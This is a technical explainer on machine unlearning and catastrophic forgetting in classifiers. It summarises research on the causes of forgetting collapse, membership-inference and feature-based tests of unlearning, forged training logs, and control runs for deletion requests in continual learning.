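Suppose an old fact's correct answer has a logit of 5, the highest wrong answer in the same half has 3, and the highest answer in the other half has 1. If training on new facts adds 6 to every logit in the other half, the model gives a wrong answer from that half, with a logit of 7. The correct answer still has the highest logit in its own half.

Palit and colleagues derive the shared shift behind the collapse from a simplified model in which fact $i$ has the input

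$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all facts, as the wording of a question might be, and $e_i$ is specific to one fact. A layer of weights turns $k_i$ into an internal representation $h_i$. When the model trains on new facts, the representation of an old fact $a$ changes at the rate

$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient of the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $a$, so all old representations shift together. The errors have a common direction because all the new answers are in one half. When the new answers came from both halves, the collapse largely disappeared.

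The reversal comes from the normalisation layer mentioned earlier. If the shift has length $s$ and the part specific to a fact has length $\sigma$, the specific part contributes a share of $\sigma/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$ after the layer rescales the representation. With $s = 3\sigma$, this is only 0.32. Palit and colleagues derive how the shift changes over time:

$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{own}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

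Here $d$ is the number of features, $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers to the new facts, and $\gamma_{\text{own}}$ measures how much the specific parts of the new facts do. At first these specific parts point to wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{own}}$ is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts, $\gamma_{\text{own}}$ is positive and a large shift weakens the right answers, so training reduces the shift. $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ falls to nearly zero as soon as the model's predictions move to the correct half, so it no longer sustains the shift.

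Several interventions support this explanation. In the simplified model, recall never recovered without normalisation. In the model trained on biographies, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in the logits for old facts of the same type and subtracted it from each fact's logits. This removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. An average over so many people can't contain each person's answer, so those answers must still have been in the network.

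They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, on facts it already knew. After training it on new facts, they removed the strongest direction of change from each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit involved no retraining on the old facts, so the model had not relearned them.

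Without such an edit, recall returned when the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product hints at the manufacturer, so the shared direction remains useful and training never removes it.

The erosion is separate from the collapse. In the simplified model, blocking the shared change throughout training prevented the collapse, but recall after 5,000 steps was still only 45%, compared with 51% without the block. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts did little to stop the erosion. It raised the lowest recall of the other old facts from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

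### From facts to faces

The collapse probably also happens in image classifiers, since class-incremental training also pushes the network in a shared direction, towards the new classes. The recovery is less likely, because in the simplified model the collapse was permanent without a layer just before the output that gives every input's features the same length. A standard ResNet normalises each feature across a batch of images, but it has no such layer. New image classes may also behave more like the real products than the invented people, since looking like an animal is a good hint that the right label is one of the animals.

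The ranking of the old classes relative to each other also seems to survive less well. In Hidekel and Raviv's digit experiment, an unprotected network scored only 29.8% when choosing among only the five old digits, where guessing would give 20%. The comparable figure for old facts was 86% at the worst point. The 20.8% in the experiment by Davari and colleagues also came from a choice among only the ten old classes. An equal drop in all the old classes' scores could not explain either result.

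The rest of the training data also reveals more about a face than about a birthday. A network that has learned to distinguish nineteen other people will have features that partly distinguish person 7, so recovering a class is weaker evidence of memory than recovering an arbitrary fact. The experiments by Hess and colleagues suggest that plain training would leave little that is specific to class 7, and that a probe would mostly detect this general ability. LwF and replay keep more, so a class trained with either could also score 4% while the network's features still clearly distinguish it.

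## How is unlearning tested when a model was trained only once?

Unlearning is easiest to test on a model that learned all its classes together. Suppose the company had trained the door classifier on photographs of all twenty employees at once. Person 7 asks for deletion, and an engineer runs an unlearning procedure. For reference, the company also trains a new model from scratch on only the other nineteen people. Most tests compare the unlearned model with this retrained model.

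### Accuracy, and how masking defeats it

The usual tests start with accuracy on four sets of images. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) defines these as the training images of the forget class, the training images of the retained classes, and held-out test images of each. The target is always the retrained model's accuracy. When a whole class is to be forgotten, the target accuracy on that class is zero, because the retrained model never learned to predict it.

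Kim and colleagues combine the four comparisons into one score. If $A_u$ and $A_r$ are the accuracies of the unlearned and retrained models on a set of images $S$, the score is

$$\prod_{S} \big(1 - |A_u(S) - A_r(S)|\big)$$

One experiment removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. DUCK, a method that moves the features of each forget image towards the average of the nearest wrong class, left 0.9% accuracy on the forget classes. Its accuracy on the retained classes differed from the retrained model's by 1.4 points on training images and 1.1 points on test images. Its score is $0.991 \times 0.986 \times 0.991 \times 0.989 \approx 0.96$. Gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the loss on the forget images, also reduced forget accuracy to 1.5%, but its accuracy on the retained training images fell to 11.4%, so it scored only 0.12.

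The score penalises methods that badly damage the model, but it can't detect a method that barely changes it. Suppose the engineer masks class 7 by deleting its output. This reduces forget accuracy to 0% without changing the features, as would making $b_7$ a large negative number. Accuracy on the other nineteen people can't fall, because masking only changes predictions that were "person 7", and those were wrong for everyone else. Anyone who kept a copy of $w_7$ and $b_7$ could put them back, and the model would recognise person 7 as well as before.

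### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to infer from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. It works because networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell retained training images from unseen test images by the network's confidence, then applied it to the forget images. The score is the percentage of forget images that it classifies as unseen. The retrained model scored 100%, DUCK 99% and gradient ascent 98%, even though gradient ascent had destroyed most of what the network had learned. Kim and colleagues argue that an attack designed for single images isn't well suited to checking the removal of a whole class.

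The attack is also weaker when the request covers only some images of a class, because it applies the same rule to easy and difficult images. Suppose that models that learned and then unlearned a clear photograph give the correct class a probability of about 0.88, while models that were never trained on it give 0.73. For a blurred photograph, the figures are 0.27 and 0.12. The log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are then roughly 2 and 1 for the clear photograph and −1 and −2 for the blurred one. If the log-odds vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best single threshold for both photographs correctly identifies whether a model was trained on the photograph 67% of the time. Using a separate threshold for each photograph raises this to 84%.

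Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, propose U-LiRA, an attack that calibrates itself for each image. It trains many models with the image and applies the unlearning procedure to them, and trains many others without the image. It then fits a normal distribution to the log-odds in each group. If the model under test gives log-odds $s$, the estimated probability that it once trained on the image is

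$$\frac{N(s;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2)}{N(s;\, \mu_u, \sigma_u^2) + N(s;\, \mu_r, \sigma_r^2)}$$

where $N$ is the density of the normal distribution, $u$ stands for the unlearned models and $r$ for the models that never had the image. For the clear photograph, $s = 1.8$ gives 0.77. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two distributions would coincide and the answer would always be 0.5.

To test this, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per network, each with 200 images from the same class. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best single-rule attack were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two most successful methods, the single-rule attack was right less than 55% of the time, close to guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. One of those methods was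 SCRUB, which trains the network to move its outputs away from the original network's on the forget images and match them on the retained ones.

Unlearning can also weaken privacy for people who did not ask to have their data removed. A method that combines gradient ascent on the forget images with ordinary training on the retained ones made nearly 70% of the retained images easier to identify as training data. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the extra training increases overfitting to the retained images.

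A failed attack is only weak evidence that unlearning worked, because a better attack might succeed. Successful attacks are more informative, and Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use them to compute a lower bound on the $\varepsilon$ in the definition of approximate unlearning. They divide some of the data into batches, train a model on a random half of those batches together with the retained data, and then unlearn that half. An auditor guesses from the unlearned model which batches were used in training, and may leave out uncertain ones. They repeat the whole procedure many times.

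If every unlearned model is within $\varepsilon$ of a retrained one, with $\delta = 0$, then any two unlearned models are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, which limits how well the auditor can guess. In the simplest case there are two equally likely possibilities, and an auditor who is right with probability $p$ shows that

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A success rate of 99% would imply that $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.3. The lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ often exceeded 50 for methods without a formal guarantee, such as gradient ascent and fine-tuning on the retained data. At that level, $e^\varepsilon$ is above $10^{21}$ and the definition offers no real protection. Methods with a formal guarantee had very small lower bounds, which is consistent with their guarantees but doesn't prove them. The audit has to run training and unlearning repeatedly, so it tests a procedure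 and can't certify a single finished model.

### What a retrained model calls the missing class

When the request covers a whole class, one useful clue is what the model calls images of that class. A network trained on CIFAR-10 without automobiles mostly calls them trucks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, built an attack on this fact, which they call a class membership inference attack. (*Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023) had already used that name for attacks that try to find out whether a model ever saw a given class.)

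For each retained class, a small classifier uses only that class's logit to separate its images from those of the other retained classes. The test counts how many images of the forget class each classifier accepts. In the retrained networks, the truck classifier accepted 90% of images of automobiles, the forget class. It accepted 77% after fine-tuning on the retained classes and 10% after SCRUB. After SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget class, it accepted 7%.

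The table gives their results for removing one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. Forget accuracy was below 1% for every method shown.

| Method | Accuracy on retained classes | Ordinary membership attack (100% is best) | Accepted as the most similar class | U-LiRA accuracy (50% is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.8% | 100% | 95.3% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 85.6% | 96.5% | 84.8% | 72.6% |
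| Sparse fine-tuning | 93.2% | 100% | 14.2% | 98.3% |
| SalUn | 92.1% | 96.3% | 9.6% | 97.5% |
| SCRUB | 91.1% | 85.0% | 10.2% | 71.9% |
| TREW | 94.3% | 97.7% | 95.8% | 71.1% |

Sparse fine-tuning, which pushes many weights towards zero, got a perfect score in the ordinary attack, but U-LiRA distinguished the networks it produced from retrained ones 98.3% of the time. The U-LiRA figures are rough because Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used only three unlearned and three retrained networks, while Hayes and colleagues had 128 of each for every image.

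The same clue can expose masking. Deleting output 7 rescales the remaining probabilities to

$$\tilde p(o \mid x) = \frac{p(o \mid x)}{1 - p(7 \mid x)}$$

Suppose the original classifier gives a photograph of person 7 a probability of 0.90 for person 7, 0.06 for person 3 and 0.04 for person 5. Masking removes person 7 and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that retrained networks favour the most similar class more strongly than this rescaling does. If person 3 resembles person 7 most, a retrained classifier would probably give person 3 well over 0.6. An outsider with a few photographs of person 7 might therefore detect the masking without seeing the features.

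TREW, their own method, trains the network towards a corrected version of these probabilities:

$$q(o \mid x) \propto \tilde p(o \mid x)\, e^{\beta s_o}$$

Here $s_o$ measures how similar class $o$ is to the forget class, using the angle between their output weights, and $\beta$ is set to 10. If person 3's similarity is 0.2 higher than person 5's, their probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.92 and 0.08. TREW almost matches retraining in the test it was designed to pass. In the U-LiRA test, it did only slightly better than SCRUB, and its score was still well above 50%.

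### Forgetting too much

SCRUB and SalUn fail the automobile test because they make the network too unlikely to give any plausible answer for the forget images. A network that hardly ever mistakes an automobile for a truck is behaving unusually, which suggests that someone trained it on automobiles and then tried to remove them.

Over-forgetting is even easier to see when the request covers only some images of a class, such as three of person 7's fifty photographs. A model retrained without those three would probably still name the person in them correctly. If the engineer lowers accuracy on them to zero while the model still recognises the person in the other 47, the errors show which photographs the company deleted.

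Hayes and colleagues observed the same effect in a language model. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers and 300 unusual ones, including 100 pairs of random character strings, until it had memorised the unusual ones. They then tried to remove the random strings by training further on the rest of the data. The strings were hardest to identify after two passes, then became easier to identify again. By the tenth pass, U-LiRA was as accurate as before unlearning, because the model's loss on the strings had become abnormally high.

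Stopping unlearning at the right moment is difficult because models forget examples at different speeds. Hayes and colleagues tried to stop unlearning each random string once its loss reached the level typical of models that had never been trained on it. The loss on many strings kept rising afterwards, probably because unlearning one random string raises the loss on others. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

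Matching the retrained model removes this clue, but someone with copies of the model from before and after the request can still find others by comparing them. If the old version gives person 7 a high probability and the new one splits the probability between persons 3 and 5, the change suggests a deletion, even if the company retrained from scratch.

### Comparing the features

Tests of a network's output can miss that its features have barely changed. To check the features, Kim and colleagues compare two networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, they calculate how similar the features of every pair of images are, then measure how well the two sets of similarities agree. A score of 100 means complete agreement.

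They also test how useful the features are for new data. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each image the most common label among the five images with the most similar features. The table shows results for 200 bird species from CUB, after 100 random ImageNet classes were removed. The last column combines CKA and nearest-neighbour accuracy over CUB and two other datasets.

| Method | Accuracy score | CKA with the retrained network, on birds | Nearest-neighbour accuracy on birds | Feature score |
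|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 82.1 | 43.4% | – |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 100 | 36.9% | 1.00 |
| DUCK | 0.96 | 83.2 | 39.0% | 0.85 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 84.7 | 43.3% | 0.84 |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 63.8 | 42.2% | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.78 | 79.0 | 39.0% | 0.81 |
| SalUn | 0.15 | 8.0 | 8.0% | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 9.8 | 10.4% | 0.06 |

Pseudo-labelling trains the network to predict, for each forget image, the retained label that the original network ranked highest. This took 30 minutes, compared with 78 hours for retraining, and did well on accuracy. But the resulting features were as good for recognising birds as the original network's, while retraining without the 100 forget classes made them 6.5 points worse. This suggests that most of those classes' influence on the features remained after pseudo-labelling. SalUn and gradient ascent, by contrast, ruined the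 features for everything.

Every unlearned network in the study was more similar, as measured by CKA, to the original network than to the retrained one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly change the last layer. They also found that applying the methods to the last layer alone gave similar accuracy scores, which supports this conclusion. The CKA comparison by itself is less convincing, because an unlearned network starts from the original's weights, while a retrained network starts from new random ones. Two networks retrained from different random weights would also differ, so the target score is the typical similarity between such networks, which is probably below 100.

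The choice of forget classes also matters. When 100 random ImageNet classes were removed, the original and retrained networks already had a CKA of about 88, because the remaining 900 classes included many similar ones. When the two networks are so alike, a test can barely distinguish successful unlearning from no unlearning. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the ImageNet classes most similar to those in the test dataset, such as the classes closest to CUB's birds, which made the original and retrained networks differ more. As the number of removed classes rose from 100 to 300, the accuracy scores of DUCK and pseudo-labelling barely changed, but their feature scores fell noticeably.

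Other measures look specifically for information about the forget class. The Information Difference Index, which Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the mutual information between a layer's features $Z$ and a label $Y$ that marks whether an image belongs to the forget class:

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the features, and $H(Y \mid Z)$ is what remains afterwards. If half of the test images show person 7 and the features separate them perfectly, the mutual information is one bit. Masking leaves it at one bit because the features don't change. A retrained network would also score above zero, since its features can partly distinguish person 7 from other people.

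Gao and colleagues examine whether the features and the output weights are still aligned. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) report in *Source-Free Class Relearning* that forget accuracy can be low merely because they are not. Suppose photographs of person 7 still form a tight cluster in the features, but the engineer has turned $w_7$ away from it. The network's output then misses person 7, but a linear probe or a comparison with each class's average features can still identify the cluster. Both checks need labelled photographs of person 7, so they could also identify a class that the network had never learned.

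### Restoring a class without its images

Dehghani and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by restoring a class without real images. Their method needs only the unlearned network and the identity of the forget class. It freezes the features and feeds random vectors into the output layer as if they were the features of images. Among the vectors that the output layer assigns to each retained class, it keeps the most confident assignments as examples of that class and relabels the least confident ones as the forget class. It then retrains the output layer on both.

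This can work for the same reason that new classes affect old scores. Training on a vector $s$ with the label "person 7" changes the score of a real photograph $x$ of that person in proportion to the overlap $s \cdot h(x)$. The vectors don't have to resemble the features of real photographs, as long as their average overlaps with the average features of person 7. Low-confidence vectors lie near the boundaries between classes, where masked or suppressed classes may have left a gap.

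The table shows accuracy on the forget class after this treatment, averaged over ten choices of forget class for each dataset. Before the treatment, accuracy was near zero in every case except SalUn on CIFAR-10, where it was 8.4%.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% |
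| SalUn | 80.9% | 35.7% | 22.8% |
| DELETE | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% |

The most important row in the table is for the retrained networks, which had never seen the forget class. The method still "restored" the class to between 33% and 47% accuracy in them. On CIFAR-10, DELETE reached 95%, far above the retrained network's 33%, which is strong evidence that something specific to the class survived. DELETE's accuracy on the other classes fell by about four points when the class was restored. On Tiny-ImageNet, most methods in the table recovered no more than the retrained networks did.

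Dehghani and colleagues do subtract the retrained network's result, but their main table gives the largest excess for any forget class. By that measure, DELETE shows a clear excess on Tiny-ImageNet, although its average recovery is below the retrained network's. The worst case matters to the person in that class, but it is a poor guide to how a method usually performs.

They also ran an older attack that uses five real images of the forget class. On Tiny-ImageNet, it restored the retrained networks to 4.2% on average and the networks from ten unlearning methods to between 37% and 86%. So the unlearned networks may still have contained traces that the random vectors missed. However, the control isn't stable, because the same attack restored the retrained networks to 39.6% on CIFAR-100.

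Different tests can disagree about the same method. On CIFAR-10, SCRUB looks no worse than retraining when tested on whether the forgotten class can be restored, but it fails badly when tested on whether the network treats automobiles as trucks. Two research teams trained the networks separately, so different settings may explain part of the disagreement. But the results are also compatible, because SCRUB may scatter the features of automobiles so widely that the class is hard to restore, while a retrained network would place them among the trucks.

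### Can any test prove how a company made a model?

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that a model's closeness to a retrained model can't prove that it has unlearned anything. Different training data can lead to the same weights, so a model trained on a photograph can be identical to one trained without it. They compare this to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, you can't tell from the castle whose brick is in the wall.

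The company could try to prove its claim with a training log that records the weights after every step and the batch of images used in that step. A verifier would repeat the steps and check that the weights match, apart from small numerical errors. Thudi and colleagues show how to forge such a log. A training step depends only on the batch's average gradient, so the company can look for another batch, without the deleted photograph, that gives nearly the same average. It can then enter that batch in the log without changing the model.

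Large batches make this easier. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the update from a single random image, the probability that the average over $b$ images is at least $\varepsilon$ away from its expected value is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and batches of 1,000 images, that is at most 10%, so most batches produce similar updates. (This $\varepsilon$ is a distance between weights, not the one in the definition of approximate unlearning.) In experiments on MNIST with batches of 1,000, the forged steps differed from the real ones by about $10^{-6}$. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) similarly use forged logs to let a model's owner plausibly deny the result of a membership attack.

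Later work has questioned how well such forgeries would survive inspection. Baluta and colleagues argue that a verifier should accept no error, because computer arithmetic is deterministic, and prove that existing attacks can't produce an exact match. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider that too strict when the verifier doesn't have the original hardware and software, since the order in which a chip adds numbers can slightly change the result. They measured these harmless differences and found that the errors in forged steps were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who bases the tolerance on these differences would catch the existing attacks.

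A better attack might still succeed, but two papers suggest it would be difficult. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches may give exactly the same gradient if pixels and labels can take any value. Finding one that consists of valid images with valid labels is much harder, and they conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible even for simple models. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the size of the set of data points that can stand in for a given one within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The bound is $\varepsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the input hardly affects the gradient. If $d - r$ is 20, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of ten billion.

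Forging the deletion of a whole class should be even harder. As shown earlier, photographs of other people always push class 7's logit down, so a plain gradient step on a batch of them can only lower $b_7$. The real log will contain steps that raised $b_7$, especially early in training, when the network was learning to recognise person 7. No batch of other people's photographs can reproduce those steps. The proof by Thudi and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes the replacement images come from the same distribution as the originals.

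These replies defend training logs but don't change the original point about finished models. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can make checkable claims only about the procedure it followed, and that someone outside the company has to be able to verify them. Even a method with a mathematical guarantee protects person 7 only if the company ran it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the company prove to person 7 that it had followed the agreed procedure without revealing anyone else's photographs. It also adds defences against two known kinds of forgery.

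## Why do these tests become ambiguous when classes arrive in stages, and which comparisons help?

When a network learns all its classes together, it recognises the forget class well until deletion is requested, so any later drop in accuracy on that class comes from the deletion procedure. A network trained in stages may lose accuracy on the class before the request, and may keep losing it afterwards. Low accuracy could then come from either the deletion procedure or catastrophic forgetting, and comparing the network with its own earlier state can't separate the two.

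In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) describe a method that learns classes in stages and deletes some on request, without storing old images. They tested it on CIFAR-10 in five stages of two classes each, but reported deletion results only for the task-incremental setting. They left out the class-incremental setting because, according to a note to the results, "every old task drops to 0% without replay, so deletion is not measurable".

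The task-incremental setting allows a comparison of three networks' final accuracy on one class from the first stage. The network that received no deletion request ended at 97.3%, the one that deleted the class after the third stage ended at 6.9%, and one that never trained on the class scored 0%. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the deletion request.

The result was different for a variant that did not distil from its previous version while learning new classes. It ended at 64.5% without a request and at 0% with one. Ordinary forgetting caused part of this loss, since even without a request the variant ended 33 points below the full method. Comparing only the final scores after a request would attribute the whole loss to deletion and make the variant look more thorough than the full method.

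### Four runs of the same stream

Suppose the door classifier has a replay buffer, person 7 asks for deletion after the second round of training, and a third group of employees joins later. An engineer could separate the causes of the final score by running the stream four times:

| Run | Trains on class 7 | Replays class 7 after the request | Applies the deletion procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-request control | yes | yes | no |
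| Buffer-only run | yes | no | no |
| Deletion run | yes | no | yes |
| Never-trained reference | no | no | no |

The buffer-only run removes person 7's photographs from the buffer and does nothing else. Here are some invented results for class 7:

| | Accuracy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right after learning the class | 90% | – |
| No-request control, at the end | 12% | 74% |
| Buffer-only run, at the end | 7% | 73% |
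| Deletion run, at the end | 3% | 70% |
| Never-trained reference, at the end | 0% | 55% |

The distance between the first accuracy and the last splits into three parts:

$$a_{\text{learned}} - a_{\text{never}} = \underbrace{(a_{\text{learned}} - a_{\text{control}})}_{\text{ordinary forgetting}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{control}} - a_{\text{deletion}})}_{\text{effect of the request}} + \underbrace{(a_{\text{deletion}} - a_{\text{never}})}_{\text{remaining influence}}$$

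In the deletion run, accuracy fell by 87 points, from 90% to 3%. It would have fallen by 78 points even without the deletion request, so the request accounts for the other 9. The buffer-only run shows that 5 of those 9 came from no longer replaying person 7's photographs, which leaves 4 for the unlearning procedure itself.

The deletion still looks fairly successful when measured by accuracy, because the request removed 9 of the 12 points by which the control exceeded the reference. The probe gives a much worse result, with the request removing only 4 of the 19 points between control and reference. The remaining 15 points reflect information about person 7 that the network would not have had without training on that person.

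The reference reaches 55% without training on person 7, so most of the deletion run's 70% comes from features that the network would have had anyway.

Published studies use parts of this design. Vahedifar and colleagues compare three of the four runs. Hess and colleagues, in experiments that omit a stage, compare networks that learned some classes with networks that did not. The proposal to run all four on one stream is an inference from these studies, not an established protocol.

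Even when all four runs are available, the subtraction has limits, because percentage points of probe accuracy are not units of information. The last difference can also be negative. If the deletion run's probe scored 48%, below the reference's 55%, the procedure would have destroyed features that the network would have had anyway.

### When accuracy has already reached zero

If the no-request control scores 0% on class 7, the deletion run can't score lower, so the measured effect of the request is zero whatever the procedure did. Vahedifar and colleagues left out this case. An engineer should compare the control with the never-trained reference before looking at the deletion run, because a test that gives those two the same score can't measure whether the request removed anything.

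*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that most existing methods bring accuracy on the class to be forgotten close to 0% after a single request, so this accuracy can be a weak test even without ordinary forgetting.

One early measure does subtract what the network had lost before the request. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Forget*, run a membership inference attack on the forget images before and after unlearning, and define the forgetting rate as

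$$\text{FR} = \frac{\text{AF} - \text{BF}}{\text{BT}}$$

BF and AF are the numbers of forget images that the attack classifies as not in the training data before and after unlearning. BT is the number it classifies as training data before unlearning. Suppose the attack classifies 20 of person 7's 50 photographs as training data before unlearning and 30 as not in the training data. After unlearning, the second number rises to 45. The forgetting rate is $(AF-BF)/BT = (45-30)/20$, or 75%, which doesn't count the 30 photographs the attack had already missed as successes.

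If the attack recognised none of the photographs before the request, the rate would be zero divided by zero. The measure also doesn't account for ordinary forgetting after the request. If the company trains on a third group before testing again, the attack might miss 40 photographs even without unlearning, and two thirds of the apparent success would be due to that training. A no-request control, in which the model gets the same training but no unlearning, would show this.

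The engineer could avoid the floor by testing right after the class is learned, when accuracy is still high, or by restricting the choice to the original ten employees. The engineer could also use a score that can keep falling, such as class 7's logit minus the highest other logit. That difference might average −1 in the control, −6 in the deletion run and −9 in the reference, even though all three have 0% accuracy.

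Such a score shows that the request changed something, but lowering $b_7$ would also change the score. To find out whether information about the class remains, the engineer has to test the features. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports three scores for each unlearned network: its own accuracy, the accuracy of a linear probe, and the accuracy of assigning each image to the class with the nearest average features. For a network trained in stages, the engineer also has to compare those scores with a no-request control and a never-trained reference.

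The choice of forget class also matters, as it did for Kim and colleagues. When classes arrive in stages, an engineer could choose forget classes on which the control and the reference clearly differ, and report how many classes did not meet this condition.

### Deleting stored photographs also causes forgetting

Training on the newcomers' photographs lowers class 7's logit, and replay no longer counteracts this once person 7's photographs leave the buffer. Accuracy on class 7 will therefore probably fall after the request even if the deletion procedure does nothing.

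The company has to delete the stored photographs anyway, so it is reasonable to attribute the resulting drop in score to the deletion request, but wrong to attribute it to the unlearning procedure. When Liu, Liu and Stone adapted ordinary replay methods to handle deletion, they removed the stored images of the unwanted stage and also trained the network to give uniform predictions for it. Either change could lower the final score, so measuring how much the training added requires a run that only removes the stored images.

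Removing the photographs may also be far from enough to make a model forget a class. *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple baseline that combines replay with further training on retained images. Accuracy on deleted classes was still between 10% and 41%, depending on the dataset and the stream. The baseline is close to a buffer-only run, except that the extra training after each request also causes some forgetting.

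The buffer can also introduce a smaller difference between the runs. Suppose it always holds 200 photographs, divided equally among everyone the network has learned. After the first stage, the control stores 20 photographs of each of ten people, while the never-trained reference stores 22 of each of nine. The reference may then remember those nine people slightly better only because it replays more photographs of them. Storing a fixed number of photographs per person removes this difference.

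### Which never-trained reference?

Two common ways to train a network without the forget class are to repeat the original stages in the same order with that class left out, and to train on all the remaining classes at once. Neither network has seen the forget class, but the two differ in almost everything that staged training affects.

Liu, Liu and Stone use the sequential version. So do Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, who write the reference after stage $t$ as

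$$w_t^{\text{ref}} = A\big((D_i)_{i \le t,\; i \notin S}\big)$$

where $D_i$ is the data of stage $i$, $S$ is the set of deleted stages and $A$ is the same staged training procedure as in the original run. The reference depends only on the retained data and their order. The unlearned network may also depend on when each request arrived.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues instead used a jointly trained network as the reference. In one experiment, a network learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time and received two deletion requests along the way. They measured how far its output probabilities were from those of the jointly trained network. Apart from the simple replay baseline, all eight methods reached exactly 0% accuracy on the deleted classes, but their distances ranged from 0.71 to 1.23.

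One of the eight, CLPU-DER++, trains a separate network for each stage that someone may later want to delete, and discards that network on request. This removes all influence of the deleted classes, so its unlearning is exact. Its distance was still 0.82, compared with 0.71 for the method that Huang, Cheng and colleagues proposed, though the spread across five runs was 0.4, so the order of the two means little. All of CLPU-DER++'s distance must come from sources other than the deleted classes, such as learning in stages. Distance from a joint reference therefore can't separate ordinary forgetting from incomplete deletion.

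The joint reference is still useful for showing how well the network could have performed on the retained classes. The two references are identical for the closed-form classifier of Huang, Tang and colleagues.

A sequential reference has also forgotten some of what it learned. If it recognises only 30% of person 3's photographs, the deletion run should not score much higher or lower on person 3. The target for unlearning is then a rather poor classifier, because that is the classifier the company would have had without the deleted data.

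The reference also depends on the order of the classes, so all four runs need the same order. Repeating the comparison with a few other orders shows whether the conclusion depends on the original order. Leaving out an entire stage is harder to handle than leaving out one class. If the request covers the whole first stage, the second stage in the reference starts from random weights, and every later stage follows one fewer round of training. Training without the data entails these changes, but they make the networks differ in many ways unrelated to the deleted classes.

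### The same stage and the same age

The engineer also has to compare the runs at the same point in the stream. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026), which studies repeated deletion requests, defines a separate reference for every phase, retrained only on the data that remain at that point.

Probe scores need to come from the same stage because later training can improve the network's features even for people it has never seen. In the invented example, the reference's probe scored 55% on person 7 at the end of the stream, but it might have scored 48% after the second stage. Comparing the deletion run's final 70% with that earlier score would overstate the remaining influence by 7 points.

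Accuracy on other classes can also fall after a request and partly recover later, as it did in Adhikari and colleagues' experiment, so a test right after the request and another at the end of the stream would give different estimates of the damage. Reporting both is best, with each compared to controls from the same stage.

A request's apparent effect depends on the age of the forget class, which is the number of stages since the network learned it. Suppose the company deletes person 14 immediately after the stage in which the network learned that person. Accuracy falls from 90% to 3% while the no-request control stays at 90%, so all 87 points are due to the request. For person 7, only 9 points of the same fall were due to the request, because ordinary forgetting had already caused the rest. The procedure may be equally good in both cases.

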